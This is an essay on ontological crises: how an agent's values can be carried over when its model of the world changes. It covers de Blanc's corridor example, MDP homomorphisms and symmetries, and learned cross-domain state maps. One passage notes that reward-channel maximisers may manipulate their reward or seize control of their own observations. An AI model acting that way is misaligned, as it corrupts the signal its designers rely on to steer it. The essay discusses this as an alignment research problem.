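# Matching states between two models from their dynamics alone, and what symmetry leaves undecided

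## Values defined on states, and what happens when the states change

An agent that plans needs a model of the states its environment can be in and how one state leads to another. Writers on artificial agents call such a model an *ontology*. The agent's values, meaning what it tries to bring about, are often numbers assigned to those states. If the agent later adopts a better model with different states, the numbers are not defined on the new states. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. People can have one too. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that the old goals no longer make sense. For artificial agents, one proposed repair is to match the new states to the old ones by how they lead to one another, and then use the match to carry the old values over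 to the new states.

### A corridor with four cells

The usual formal model of acting in an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a numerical reward R(s, a) for taking a in s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

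De Blanc gives an example small enough to work by hand. An agent stands in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from the left, and can move left or right. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is.

| Present cell | After "left" | After "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

Every transition here is certain, so each entry in the table stands for a probability of 1. De Blanc's agent also has a sensor that shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The table omits the sensor to show what the transitions alone can determine.

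The agent's goal is to stand at the right end. Its utility function on states is U(4) = 1 and U(1) = U(2) = U(3) = 0. In an MDP, a reward that depends only on the current state can express the same goal.

In reinforcement learning, "value" also means the expected sum of future rewards, with each reward shrunk by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each step spent in cell 4, the four cells have values of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. U and the transitions together determine these numbers. The values at stake in an ontological crisis are U itself, which can't be calculated from the transitions.

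In *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2020) call an MDP without its reward a *domain*. If we also ignore the names of the states, only the transition structure remains, which is the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

### A utility function that has lost its states

Suppose the agent learns that the corridor has five cells. U has an entry for each cell of the old corridor and none for any cell of the new one. If the agent reused the old cell numbers, it would go to the fourth of the five cells, but those numbers were only names. De Blanc thinks the agent should most plausibly go to the right end, but allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected. Both answers require a rule for assigning values to the new cells, and U does not contain one.

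LessWrong's *ontology identification* page describes a programmer who wants an agent to turn as much matter as possible into diamond, defined as carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The programmer knows atomic physics but not nuclear physics, so carbon atoms are basic elements of the agent's model, and the utility function counts them. If the agent then found evidence of nuclei, a sensible agent would conclude that the carbon atoms in its old model had always been atoms with six-proton nuclei, but the utility function contains no rule for making that identification.

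If an agent can only consider hypotheses about classical atoms, its simplest remaining explanation of the data is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. Even without new physics, a more efficient internal representation of diamonds would be enough to cause the problem.

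Defining utility on the agent's inputs avoids all this, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whichever model the agent uses. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, takes this approach by maximising the numbers that arrive in a reward channel. De Blanc rejects the approach, arguing that a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builders want, and that the agent may seek to manipulate it. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) raises the same objection, that the agents that do best on such a measure are likely to be the ones that seize control of their own observations.

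The objection seems right, but a goal about the world depends on some description of the world, and descriptions change. A designer could instead specify the valued objects and have the agent look for them in whatever model it learns. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) takes this approach and acknowledges that the specification may match nothing in the learned model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching.

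### Maps from the new states to the old

De Blanc's alternative is to translate the new model's states into the old model's, using a function φ called a *state map*. Since U is defined on old states, U(φ(s)) gives a utility for each new state s. Assigning utilities this way is called *value transfer*, and the resulting function is U∘φ. A map from old states to new ones could miss some new states, leaving them with no utility, and could send two old states of different utility to the same new state.

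The map may also be probabilistic. If φ(t | s) is the weight that φ gives to old state t when the agent is in new state s, the transferred utility is the average

(U∘φ)(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U(t).

A new cell that φ divides equally between old cells 3 and 4 thus gets a utility of ½.

Value transfer works mechanically for any φ, including foolish ones. Send every new cell to old cell 4, and every new cell has utility 1, which leaves the agent no reason to move. So everything depends on what makes a map good, and here the dynamics come in. Alongside φ, take an *action map* ψ that pairs each new action with an old one. Write T₁(s, a) for the state that follows s under action a in the new model, and T₀ for the same thing in the old. The two models agree perfectly when, for every new state s and every new action a,

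φ(T₁(s, a)) = T₀(φ(s), ψ(a)).

On the left, the agent steps in the new model and then maps the result to the old one. On the right, it maps first and then takes the paired step in the old model. If both routes always end in the same old state, the map *commutes* with the dynamics. Van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues (2020), in *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms*, train neural networks to satisfy a condition of this form. The idea comes from algebra. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, explains it with the doubling of whole numbers, where adding x and y and then doubling gives the same answer as doubling each and then adding.

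When transitions are uncertain, probabilities replace single outcomes. The old model's probability of reaching t must equal the new model's total probability of reaching any state that φ sends to t:

P₀(t | φ(s), ψ(a)) = Σ P₁(s′ | s, a), summed over all s′ with φ(s′) = t.

For instance, suppose the new model has eight states, which record both the agent's cell and whether a lamp is on, and the lamp is equally likely to be on or off after each step. A move right from cell 2 leads to cell 3 with the lamp on or off, each with probability ½. The map that drops the lamp sends both outcomes to old cell 3, and their probabilities add up to 1, as in the old model. Value transfer then gives utility 1 to cell 4 whether the lamp is on or off, which is surely what the agent's designer would have wanted.

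The commuting condition is too weak by itself, though. A map that sends every new state to old cell 1 and pairs every new action with "left" satisfies it perfectly but is worthless. Stepping and then mapping gives cell 1, and so does mapping and then stepping left into the wall. Van der Pol and Kipf's group ran into the same collapse in training, where mapping all states to one point can satisfy the objective, so they added a term that pushes the images of different states apart. Ravindran's definition rules out the collapse by requiring the maps to reach every state and every action of the model they map into.

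An *exact map* consists of a state map and an action map that reach every state and action in the old model and commute with the dynamics. If both are one-to-one, the exact map is an *isomorphism*, and the two models differ only in their labels. If the state map merges states, as in the lamp example, the exact map is usually called a *homomorphism*, though strictly isomorphisms are homomorphisms too.

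Ravindran also lets the pairing of actions vary from state to state, which allows more states to be merged. For example, the four-cell corridor folds in half onto a model with two states, "end" and "middle", and two moves, "out" and "in". "Out" means "left" in the left half of the corridor and "right" in the right half. Moving out from an end cell hits the wall, moving in from a middle cell leads to the other middle cell, and every case commutes. If each action has to keep its own label, the fold fails, because "left" has different effects at the two ends. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) notes that a homomorphism with fixed action labels is a bisimulation, an older notion on which two states are equivalent only if the same action has equivalent effects in both.

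De Blanc's own case has no exact map. If left is paired with left and right with right, then φ(1) = 1, because new cell 1 stays put under "left" and old cell 1 is the only old cell that does so. Successive steps right then force φ(2) = 2, φ(3) = 3, φ(4) = 4 and, since the old corridor stops there, φ(5) = 4. But a step left from new cell 5 leads to new cell 4, whose image is old cell 4, while a step left from old cell 4 leads to old cell 3. Swapping the pairing produces the mirror image of this failure, and letting the pairing vary from cell to cell does not help. Lengthening the corridor is about the mildest revision possible, and it already forces the agent to settle for a map that nearly commutes, which is what de Blanc's procedure looks for.

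### Symmetries of a single model

A one-to-one exact map from a model to itself is a *symmetry*, or automorphism. It relabels the states and actions without changing the transition structure. Every model has the trivial symmetry, which changes nothing, and the four-cell corridor has exactly one other. This symmetry reflects the cells, swapping 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, and also swaps the two moves. For example, moving right from cell 2 takes the agent to cell 3, whose reflection is cell 2. Reflecting first puts the agent in cell 3, and the swapped move, left, also takes it to cell 2. The same holds for the other seven combinations of cell and move.

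Reflecting the cells without swapping the moves does not work. Moving right from cell 2 and then reflecting gives cell 2, but reflecting first gives cell 3, and moving right from there gives cell 4. In Ravindran's gridworld example, reflecting the grid about its diagonal also requires swapping north with east and south with west. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a cart balancing a pole, where a pole falling to the left calls for the mirror image of the response to one falling to the right. *Reflex* (2026), on robot control, likewise defines a reflection as acting on a state and an action together.

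All of these works also require the reward to stay the same under the symmetry. The corridor's reflection would fail this requirement if the reward were 1 in cell 4 and 0 in cell 1. Value transfer from an old model to a new one cannot use this requirement, because the new model has no reward yet and the purpose of the map is to supply one. The relevant symmetries are therefore those of the dynamics alone, and there can be more of them than the reinforcement-learning definitions allow.

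A state's *orbit* is the set of states that symmetries can turn it into. The corridor has two orbits, {1, 4} and {2, 3}. Every state belongs to exactly one orbit, a standard result of group theory that *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) applies to problems with several agents. Orbits are harder to spot in larger models. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008), in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding an MDP's symmetries is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling, so existing graph software can find them. Symmetry starts to matter for values in the corridor because U gives different utilities to states 1 and 4, which are in the same orbit.

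### Matching without a list of pairs

Most of the difficulty would go away if the agent had a list of which new state corresponds to which old one. *Unsupervised* matching does without the list. Kim and colleagues learned state and action maps between simulated robots from demonstrations. They knew which task each demonstration showed, but had not paired the demonstrations moment by moment. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020) assumed less in *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency*. Their robots moved at random, and most of the experiments used neither a known task nor a reward to find the match.

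Both groups wanted to transfer policies, the rules by which a robot chooses its actions, rather than values, so their results are less reassuring about value transfer. An experimenter can tell that a transferred policy has gone wrong from a poor score on the target task, but has no such check for transferred values, because the values are themselves the standard for scoring.

Two models can make identical predictions with radically different internal structures, which is also a reason to doubt that a match must exist. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) takes up this point, which goes back to Quine, but adds that concepts converge a good deal in practice. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the candidate meanings beforehand. The paper's theorem gives conditions under which one agent can guarantee that a hidden variable in its model is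 a function of another agent's hidden variables. The variable must account for everything that two sets of observations have in common, and each set alone must be enough to work it out. Temperature meets both conditions for two distant portions of a gas in equilibrium. But the theorem assumes that the two agents already agree about the observations, and an agent with only the corridor's table of moves has no observations. It has only the transition structure of the two models, and the question is whether that determines the map between them well enough to transfer a utility function from one to the other.

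## The view that structure should fix the map

De Blanc thinks the structure of the two models should fix the map between their states. Both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble that reality, and they should therefore resemble each other. The names of the states are arbitrary. A programmer could call the corridor's cells a, b, c and d without changing any prediction, so renaming them should not change the goal either.

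He draws three requirements for φ from this. The map should depend on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one. He admits that the second requirement looks irrelevant, since an agent has no reason to swap its model for a relabelled copy. But few people would reject it on other grounds, and it is a special case of the third, which does matter in practice.

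### Why two models might share a structure

The history of science gives the premise some support. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall argued that when one successful theory replaces another, the mathematical structure tends to survive even where the objects do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) describes his example. Fresnel explained light by an elastic solid ether and Maxwell by an electromagnetic field, but the form of Fresnel's theory carried over.

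The same article's phlogiston example is closer to an ontological crisis, because the central object is missing from the new theory. Chemists who believed that burning releases phlogiston still agreed with Lavoisier, who explained burning by oxygen, that combustion, respiration and the calcination of metals are one kind of process, and that smelting ore is the reverse. An agent with a goal about phlogiston could at least have used this shared classification to look for a replacement.

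In 1928, M. H. A. Newman raised an objection that limits this argument. In logic, a relation is just a set of pairs (or triples, and so on), so any collection with enough members has any given structure under some relation. To claim only that the world has a certain structure is therefore to claim little more than that it contains enough things. Matching by dynamics avoids most of this problem because each model comes with a fixed relation, its transition probabilities. But the obvious way to answer Newman is to specify which relation one means, and that already goes beyond structure.

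Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, prove a theorem close to the one needed to support de Blanc's premise. They study models in which an agent's actions lead to outcomes through hidden states. In the canonical model, each state is a group of possible histories of actions and outcomes. Two histories belong to the same group when they give the same probabilities for all future outcomes under every sequence of future actions. If another model of the same actions and outcomes has states that contain no information about future outcomes beyond what the history supplies, merging the states that behave alike turns it into the canonical model, up to a renaming of states.

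The match between two such models is also unique, because the canonical model has no symmetry that moves states while keeping actions and outcomes fixed. Any two of its states differ in at least one prediction, so relabelling states in this way always changes the model.

However, an ontological crisis is likely to violate the theorem's conditions. Both models must make the same predictions, and the four-cell and five-cell corridors already differ in how many steps separate the walls. The actions and outcomes must also keep their names, which Rosas and colleagues build into their definition of a reduction. The merging also discards any difference that never shows up in an outcome. A utility function that depended on such a difference could not be defined on the merged states, which is a problem for someone like de Blanc, who wants goals to be about the world rather than the agent's inputs.

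As looser evidence of shared structure, Wentworth and Lorell note that researchers have had some success merging neural networks and grafting parts of one onto another, which would be surprising if the networks had nothing in common inside. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about hidden variables also tolerates small errors in its conditions, and a requirement that models be nearly isomorphic would need that tolerance. But the theorem covers only particular variables, and an agent could share a few of those with its successor without sharing the rest of its model.

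### Scoring a pair of maps

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. These work like the states of an MDP, except the agent sees only a sensor reading that depends on the current state. A matrix Tˣ holds the transition probabilities for move x, with one column for each present state and one row for each next state. A matrix A holds the probabilities of the sensor readings, with one column per state. As before, the subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new.

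The map φ is also a matrix. For the corridor it has four rows and five columns, and each column spreads one new cell over the old cells. De Blanc adds a map in the opposite direction, which he "fancifully" writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. With both maps, either model can simulate the other. Read from right to left, the product φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ takes a new state to the old model, applies move x there, and brings the result back. If the maps are good, the product should be close to T₁ˣ.

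To measure closeness he uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q),

summed over the possible outcomes. In the corridor every true outcome is certain, so the divergence is simply −log q, where q is the probability that the approximation gives to what actually happens. With natural logarithms that comes to 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for a probability of ½, and infinity for a probability of 0. For two matrices, D adds up the divergences of their columns.

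In the paper's printed formula, the sensor terms contain the products φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹. These can't be right, since A₀ has three rows and φ⁻¹ has four columns, so the matrices don't multiply. De Blanc's prose asks instead for A₀φ to be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ to be close to A₀, which does make sense. With that correction, the quantity to minimise is

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

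| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) | how badly the old model predicts moves in the new one |
| D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) | how badly the old model predicts sensor readings in the new one |
| Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) | how badly the new model predicts moves in the old one |
| D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹) | how badly the new model predicts sensor readings in the old one |

With the return journey, the worthless map that sends every new cell to old cell 1 would also score poorly. It would give every new cell the same prediction for a given move, although the move takes them to different places.

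A LessWrong commenter, under *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, complained that the paper gives no reason for choosing this divergence, which is not symmetrical. The complaint about motivation is fair, but the asymmetry does less harm than it might seem. The formula contains each comparison in both directions, so exchanging the old and new models (along with φ and φ⁻¹) leaves the total the same. The choice does encourage maps that hedge, because the penalty is infinite for ruling out something that happens and only small for being vague.

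### From four cells to five

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random numbers, changes them a little at a time and keeps the changes that improve the score. Different starting points led to several local optima, where no small change helps but a distant map might still do better. The best φ from ten runs was this:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
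| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The end cells map to the end cells, and the extra cell in the middle splits about evenly between old cells 2 and 3. Since U is 1 on old cell 4 and 0 elsewhere, the transferred utilities are the bottom row, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the agent still walks to the right end. The uncertainty about the middle cell makes no difference because old cells 2 and 3 both have utility 0. If the goal had been to stand in old cell 3, the agent would have given new cell 4 a utility of 1 and new cell 3 about ½.

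De Blanc remarks that mapping a cell to the other model and back nearly recovers the starting cell. This is true for the cells at the ends, but new cell 3 maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and to cells 2 and 4 with probabilities of 0.360 and 0.355.

The predictions are also inaccurate in the middle. Suppose the agent moves right from new cell 3. The map φ puts it in old cell 2 or old cell 3 with about equal weight, and the move takes it to old cell 3 or old cell 4. The return map sends old cell 4 to new cell 5, and old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715. The correct result, new cell 4, therefore gets probability 0.36, while cell 5 gets 0.50. This one prediction adds about 1.0 to the score. A perfect match would score 0. The published matrices score about 6.9 in total, and nearly all of that comes from the moves.

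That is one success on a very small problem, and de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different sizes, and an agent whose sensors or motors change. He would also like an agent to stop separating uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about the state of the world within a model, perhaps by using a single model in which only some states have utilities. Another LessWrong commenter thought it was too early to look for an algorithm, because choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems.

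### How much the labels decide

In the corridor example, only the states lose their names. "Left" and "right" mean the same in both models, and so do the sensor's readings for the left end, the right end and neither. De Blanc treats the available moves and readings as fixed properties of the agent's body, which is reasonable, since an agent that changes its mind about the length of a corridor still has the same motors. But matching the states depends heavily on these shared labels, so the example supports structure alone less than it first appears to.

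The sensor readings determine the transferred values, whatever the moves do. New cell 5 always produces the right-end reading, and old cell 4 is the only old cell that does. A map that predicts the readings perfectly must therefore send new cell 5, and no other new cell, to old cell 4, so U∘φ is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1).

The readings also rule out the reflected map, which swaps left and right. That map predicts a right-end reading at the left end of the new corridor, so it assigns zero probability to the reading that actually occurs, and its score is infinite.

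If we remove the sensor but keep the names of the moves, the reflection of de Blanc's map still has an infinite score. It sends new cell 4 to old cell 2. A step left from there leads to old cell 1, which the reflected return map sends to new cell 5. The reflected map thus predicts that moving left takes the agent one cell to the right. The infinite score rules this map out, so the agent won't end up at the wrong wall.

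But the names of the moves determine less of the map than the sensor did. One possible map leaves new cells 1 to 4 with their old numbers and sends new cell 5 to old cell 4 as well. Its return map sends old cell 3 to new cell 3 with probability ¾ and to new cell 4 with probability ¼, and divides old cell 4 equally between new cells 4 and 5. Without the sensor terms, this pair scores about 5.0, which is better than the 6.9 of de Blanc's matrices. It gives both new cell 4 and new cell 5 a utility of 1, so the agent could stop one step short of the wall, which de Blanc considered plausible only at a stretch. Sending two new cells to the leftmost old cell instead gives exactly the same score, but then only new cell 5 has a utility of 1.

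With neither label, the search may pair "left" in one model with "right" in the other. The reflection of de Blanc's map then scores as well as the original, because the reflection is a symmetry of the old corridor. Under the reflected map, the transferred utility function sends the agent to the left wall. The transition structure doesn't rule out this map, though either label would.

### When the new model is finer

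Even a faithful map can transfer values badly if the new model has much more detail. Suppose a robot believes that a line has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and values each position by its number. It then discovers that there are a hundred, numbered 0 to 99. The natural map, which the evidence for the discovery would probably suggest, sends each block of ten new positions to one old position. U∘φ is then a step function, with a value of 0 on the first ten positions, 1 on the next ten, and so on up to 9 on the last ten. Moving from 81 to 89 gains the robot nothing, and moving from 89 to 90 gains it 1. A robot that wanted to get as far along the line as possible now has no reason to go beyond position 90.

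One remedy is to treat the map as a constraint on the new utility function. The average utility over each block of ten must equal the old value, and the robot chooses the function its designer considered most plausible beforehand among those that satisfy this. If the designer favours functions without bends, the result is a straight line, (x − 4.5)/10 at position x. The designer has to supply this preference for smoothness, and could instead prefer simplicity or treating symmetric states alike.

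Another, simpler reply is that φ is probabilistic, so it can shift its weight gradually from one old position to the next, which makes the average utility rise gradually too. If the weights at new position x average out to old position x/11, utility climbs evenly from 0 to 9. Similarly, if the old cells have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, De Blanc's own matrix would give the five new cells utilities of 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

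This shows that a smooth map exists, but not that the search would find one. A single step on the finer line may cover a tenth of the old distance, and time steps of different sizes are among the problems de Blanc leaves open. It is also unclear whether averaging is right. Weights of one half usually express ignorance, but an agent in the middle of the five-cell corridor knows exactly where it is. No single old cell corresponds to that place, and the dynamics can't determine whether its value should be the average of its neighbours' values.

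### Measuring how badly two models disagree

Both the hedged middle cell and the imperfect predictions come from models that don't quite fit together. Stuart Armstrong (2021) proposes a way to measure the misfit in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*. A model here is a set of features, such as pressure, volume and temperature, with a probability distribution over the possible worlds that their values describe. A relation r links worlds in the old model to worlds in the new one. If the two distributions fit together perfectly along r, a single joint distribution over the linked pairs yields both, and the models are consistent descriptions of one underlying reality. This condition makes de Blanc's premise precise, but real changes of theory often don't meet it. The ideal gas laws, for instance, ignore molar mass and only approximate a model of bouncing atoms.

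A companion post, *Generalised models*, calls such an imperfect link r an imperfect morphism and gives it a score, L(r), which is the smallest total change in the two models' probabilities that would make them fit together along r. Suppose the old model gives a lamp a 50% chance of being on, the new model gives it 60%, and r links "on" with "on" and "off" with "off". Matching the new model's probabilities to the old model's changes each by 0.1, so L(r) is 0.2. The score is 0 exactly when the fit is perfect.

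Armstrong suggests using L(r) to judge how severe an ontological crisis is, but notes that it combines several things. A low score may mean that the two models make very similar predictions, or that they differ only in unlikely situations. The difference between these cases matters for an agent's values, because the agent may set out to bring about an unlikely situation. The score also does not depend on how differently the two models describe the world, so long as their probabilities agree.

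An agent also could not find the right relation by minimising L(r). If r links every old world to every new one, the score is already 0, because choosing a world from each model independently reproduces both distributions. The agent can use L(r) to evaluate a match between two models, but it has to find the match some other way.

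## Learning the map by requiring that predictions agree

De Blanc found his map by adjusting the entries of a small table. That would not work for a robot whose state is a camera image or a list of dozens of joint angles and speeds. Roboticists have instead trained neural networks on recordings from two environments, without anyone matching the recordings moment by moment. They wanted to transfer policies, but their methods rely on a state map from the robot's new environment to its old one, which is also the direction required for value transfer.

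### Translating there and back

The technique comes from image editing. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, wanted to turn horses into zebras without any pairs of pictures that showed the same scene both ways. Their system, CycleGAN, has a translator φ that turns an image x from one collection into an image for the other. A separate network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that an image really belongs to the other collection. In the standard form of this *adversarial* training, D changes so as to increase

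L_adv = E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(φ(x)))]

and φ changes so as to decrease it. Here E is an average over the images, and y is a genuine member of the other collection. When φ can do no better, its output as a whole has the same distribution as the genuine images.

That leaves open which horse becomes which zebra. The problem is "highly under-constrained", as the CycleGAN paper puts it, so the system also trains a translator in the other direction. Call it φ⁻¹, in de Blanc's loose notation. A *cycle-consistency* loss then penalises any failure to get back to the starting image. In the form given by *Paired and Unpaired Image to Image Translation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025), it is

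L_cyc = E‖φ⁻¹(φ(x)) − x‖ + E‖φ(φ⁻¹(y)) − y‖,

where the double bars add up the absolute differences, pixel by pixel. The full loss is an adversarial term for each direction plus λ·L_cyc, where λ sets how much the round trip counts.

The round trip rules out merging two images into one, but it does little to narrow the choice among one-to-one maps. In two identical four-cell corridors with unlabelled cells, an agent that moves left and right at random spends equal time in every cell in the long run, so the discriminators have no differences in frequency to use. All 24 one-to-one pairings of the cells have a cycle loss of exactly 0. One of them sends cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 to cells 3, 1, 4 and 2, so each step between neighbours in one corridor becomes a jump of two or three cells in the other.

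Zhang and colleagues make the same point about time. A translator can map one robot's present observation to the other robot's *next* observation without changing the cycle loss, as long as the return translator undoes the time shift.

If the agent in the corridor had favoured the right-hand end, some cells would have turned up more often than others, and the discriminators could have rejected many of the shuffled maps. The way someone gathers the recordings therefore provides information about the map, separate from the dynamics.

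### Requiring the next step to agree

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues added a constraint that they called *dynamics cycle-consistency*. Say that the robot already has a policy for an old environment and must now act in a new one. Recordings from each environment consist of triples (s, a, s′), which give a state, the action taken there and the state that followed. Besides discriminators, the method uses four networks:

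| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| State translator φ | new state | old state |
| Action translator ψ | new state and new action | old action |
| Return action translator ω | old state and old action | new action |
| Forward model F | old state and old action | predicted next old state |

To use the old policy, the robot translates its observation with φ, looks up what the policy would do there, and translates that action back with ω. The training loss that involves the dynamics is

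L_dyn = E‖φ(s′) − F(φ(s), ψ(s, a))‖,

averaged over the steps recorded in the new environment. This is the commuting condition for an exact map, with F standing in for the old dynamics and with the strict requirement turned into an error that training can reduce. Of the 24 pairings of the two corridors, only the true one and its reflection bring this error to 0.

The complete loss is

L = λ₀·L_dyn + λ₁·[L_adv(ψ) + L_adv(ω) + L_cyc(ψ, ω)] + λ₂·L_adv(φ).

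The adversarial terms keep translated states and actions within the range of the recordings, and L_cyc(ψ, ω) penalizes any change in an action after it is translated there and back. There is no return translator for states, and Zhang and colleagues found that their applications needed a two-way map only for actions.

The forward model F is needed because training uses gradients, and gradients can't pass through a physical robot or an ordinary simulator. F learns to predict the next state from recordings of the old environment, and then its parameters are frozen. If F kept learning along with φ, φ could map every state to zero and F could always predict zero, which would reduce L_dyn to zero. Van der Pol and Kipf's group encountered this collapse when they trained their networks.

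Freezing F does not by itself rule out worthless maps. Even with a perfectly accurate F, the map that sends every new cell to old cell 1 and every new action to "left" has an L_dyn of 0. Zhang and colleagues report a similar failure in practice: when they trained everything at once, φ and ψ produced invalid states and actions for which the forward model's predictions still agreed.

They used two remedies. The first was the discriminators, which can easily detect a translator that outputs only cell 1. In a test on a simulated runner, leaving out the discriminator made both the state estimates and the transferred policy much worse. The second was to alternate, training the action translators for 5,000 steps with φ fixed and then φ for 5,000 steps with the action translators fixed. They also began with a sensible action map, so that φ was "grounded on good action mappings" from the start. They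 present this as a way to stabilise training, but a good starting action map can also determine which of several equally good state maps the training reaches.

### What each experiment held fixed

The simulated experiments ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Most used 50,000 recordings of random movement from each environment as training data. None tested the dynamics alone, because each kept some other link between the two environments.

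| Experiment | What differed | What the experimenters supplied | What training had to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed physics | mass or joint inertia | identical states | action maps |
| Images to states | camera images in place of joint readings | identical actions | state map |
| Images and physics | both of the above | action maps that began as the identity | state and action maps |
| Changed body | an extra leg or limb | action maps that began from the shared joints | state and action maps |
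| Real arm | video of a real arm, states of a simulated one | identical actions | state map |

The changed-physics experiment does not match states, because φ is the identity. Zhang and colleagues tripled a joint-inertia setting of HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, and compared scores in the altered simulator. The old policy scored 3,651 without translation and 3,997 with translated actions, while a policy trained in the altered simulator scored 6,769. Scores on three other tasks also improved, and the fifth task, reaching for a point, had a success rate of 100% with or without translation. Every improvement was smaller than the spread the paper reports for the untranslated policy. The recordings came from a trained policy, not from random movement. CycleGAN's action translations were close to random, so the paper reports no scores for them.

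The image experiment is much closer to what value transfer requires. The new environment showed the robot only as pictures, in stacks of three frames to capture motion, and φ had to recover the joint angles and speeds. The simulator provides the true state behind each picture, so φ can be checked directly and not just through the policy.

| Task | State error, CycleGAN | State error, with dynamics | Score, CycleGAN | Score, with dynamics | Score, trained on images |
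|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 2.07 | 0.57 | −119 | 1,504 | 3,689 |
| FingerSpin (spinning an object) | 1.92 | 0.23 | 0 | 341 | 765 |
| FetchReach (reaching a point) | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0% | 92% | 100% |

A random translator had errors of 2.18, 1.61 and 0.87 on these tasks, so CycleGAN did about as badly as chance, and nearly all the improvement came from using the dynamics. This is good evidence that a state map can be found without pairs. But the two environments shared their actions exactly, with the same numbers sent to the same motors. The same thing happens in a corridor with no sensor when the moves keep their names, which rules out the reflected map.

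Zhang and colleagues left two harder tasks out of the table because even a network trained on the same number of correctly paired images and states did poorly on them. In a further HalfCheetah test, they supplied the correct pairs and added L_dyn. The state error rose slightly, but the policy did better, perhaps because it reached states that the random recordings had not covered.

The real-robot experiment used an uncalibrated camera to film an xArm making random movements, which gave 11,000 triples of image, action and next image. The task was to find the position of the arm's tip in a simulator's coordinates. On 1,000 random test movements the average error was 0.025, compared with 0.18 for CycleGAN and 0.30 for a random translator. On 100 smooth movements it was 0.033, compared with 0.21 for CycleGAN and 0.18 for the random translator. Recovering seven joint positions instead of the tip's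 position gave slightly larger tip errors of 0.031 on the random movements and 0.044 on the smooth ones.

Here the shared actions do a great deal of the work. An action is a displacement of the tip, so away from the limits of the arm's reach the condition is roughly

φ(s′) = φ(s) + a.

If one map satisfies this condition, so does the same map shifted by any constant, and no other map does as long as the movements connect all the positions. The actions fix the map's direction and scale, and the discriminator can fix the shift by comparing the range of translated positions with the range in the simulator. If ψ could reverse every displacement, a map rotated by 180 degrees would satisfy the condition just as well. An action gives only a change in position, which is why Zhang and colleagues say there is no shortcut to the position itself, but these changes determine most of the map.

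When both the pictures and the physics differed, the action translators started as the identity and only φ was trained at first. On HalfCheetah, the method scored 856 when the action translators stayed fixed and 1,251 when they were later trained too. CycleGAN scored −226 on the same task.

The changed-body experiments come closest to a real change of ontology, since neither the states nor the actions correspond exactly. A three-legged HalfCheetah scored 2,471 using the policy of a two-legged one, which scored 6,270 in its own body. A four-limbed swimmer scored 204 using the policy of a three-limbed swimmer, which itself scored 366. CycleGAN scored −43 and 14 on the same two transfers. The transferred policies' scores are impressive for robots that had only moved at random. However, the joints that both bodies had began with matching actions, and each new joint began by copying its nearest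 original neighbour.

Zhang and colleagues reply that the starting map establishes no correspondence, because a policy transferred with that map alone failed. I don't think the failure settles it, because a starting map can be far too crude to run a policy and still put the training nearer to one solution than to its mirror image. A run that started from the mirrored pairing of joints would have tested whether this happened.

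### Alignment from demonstrations of shared tasks

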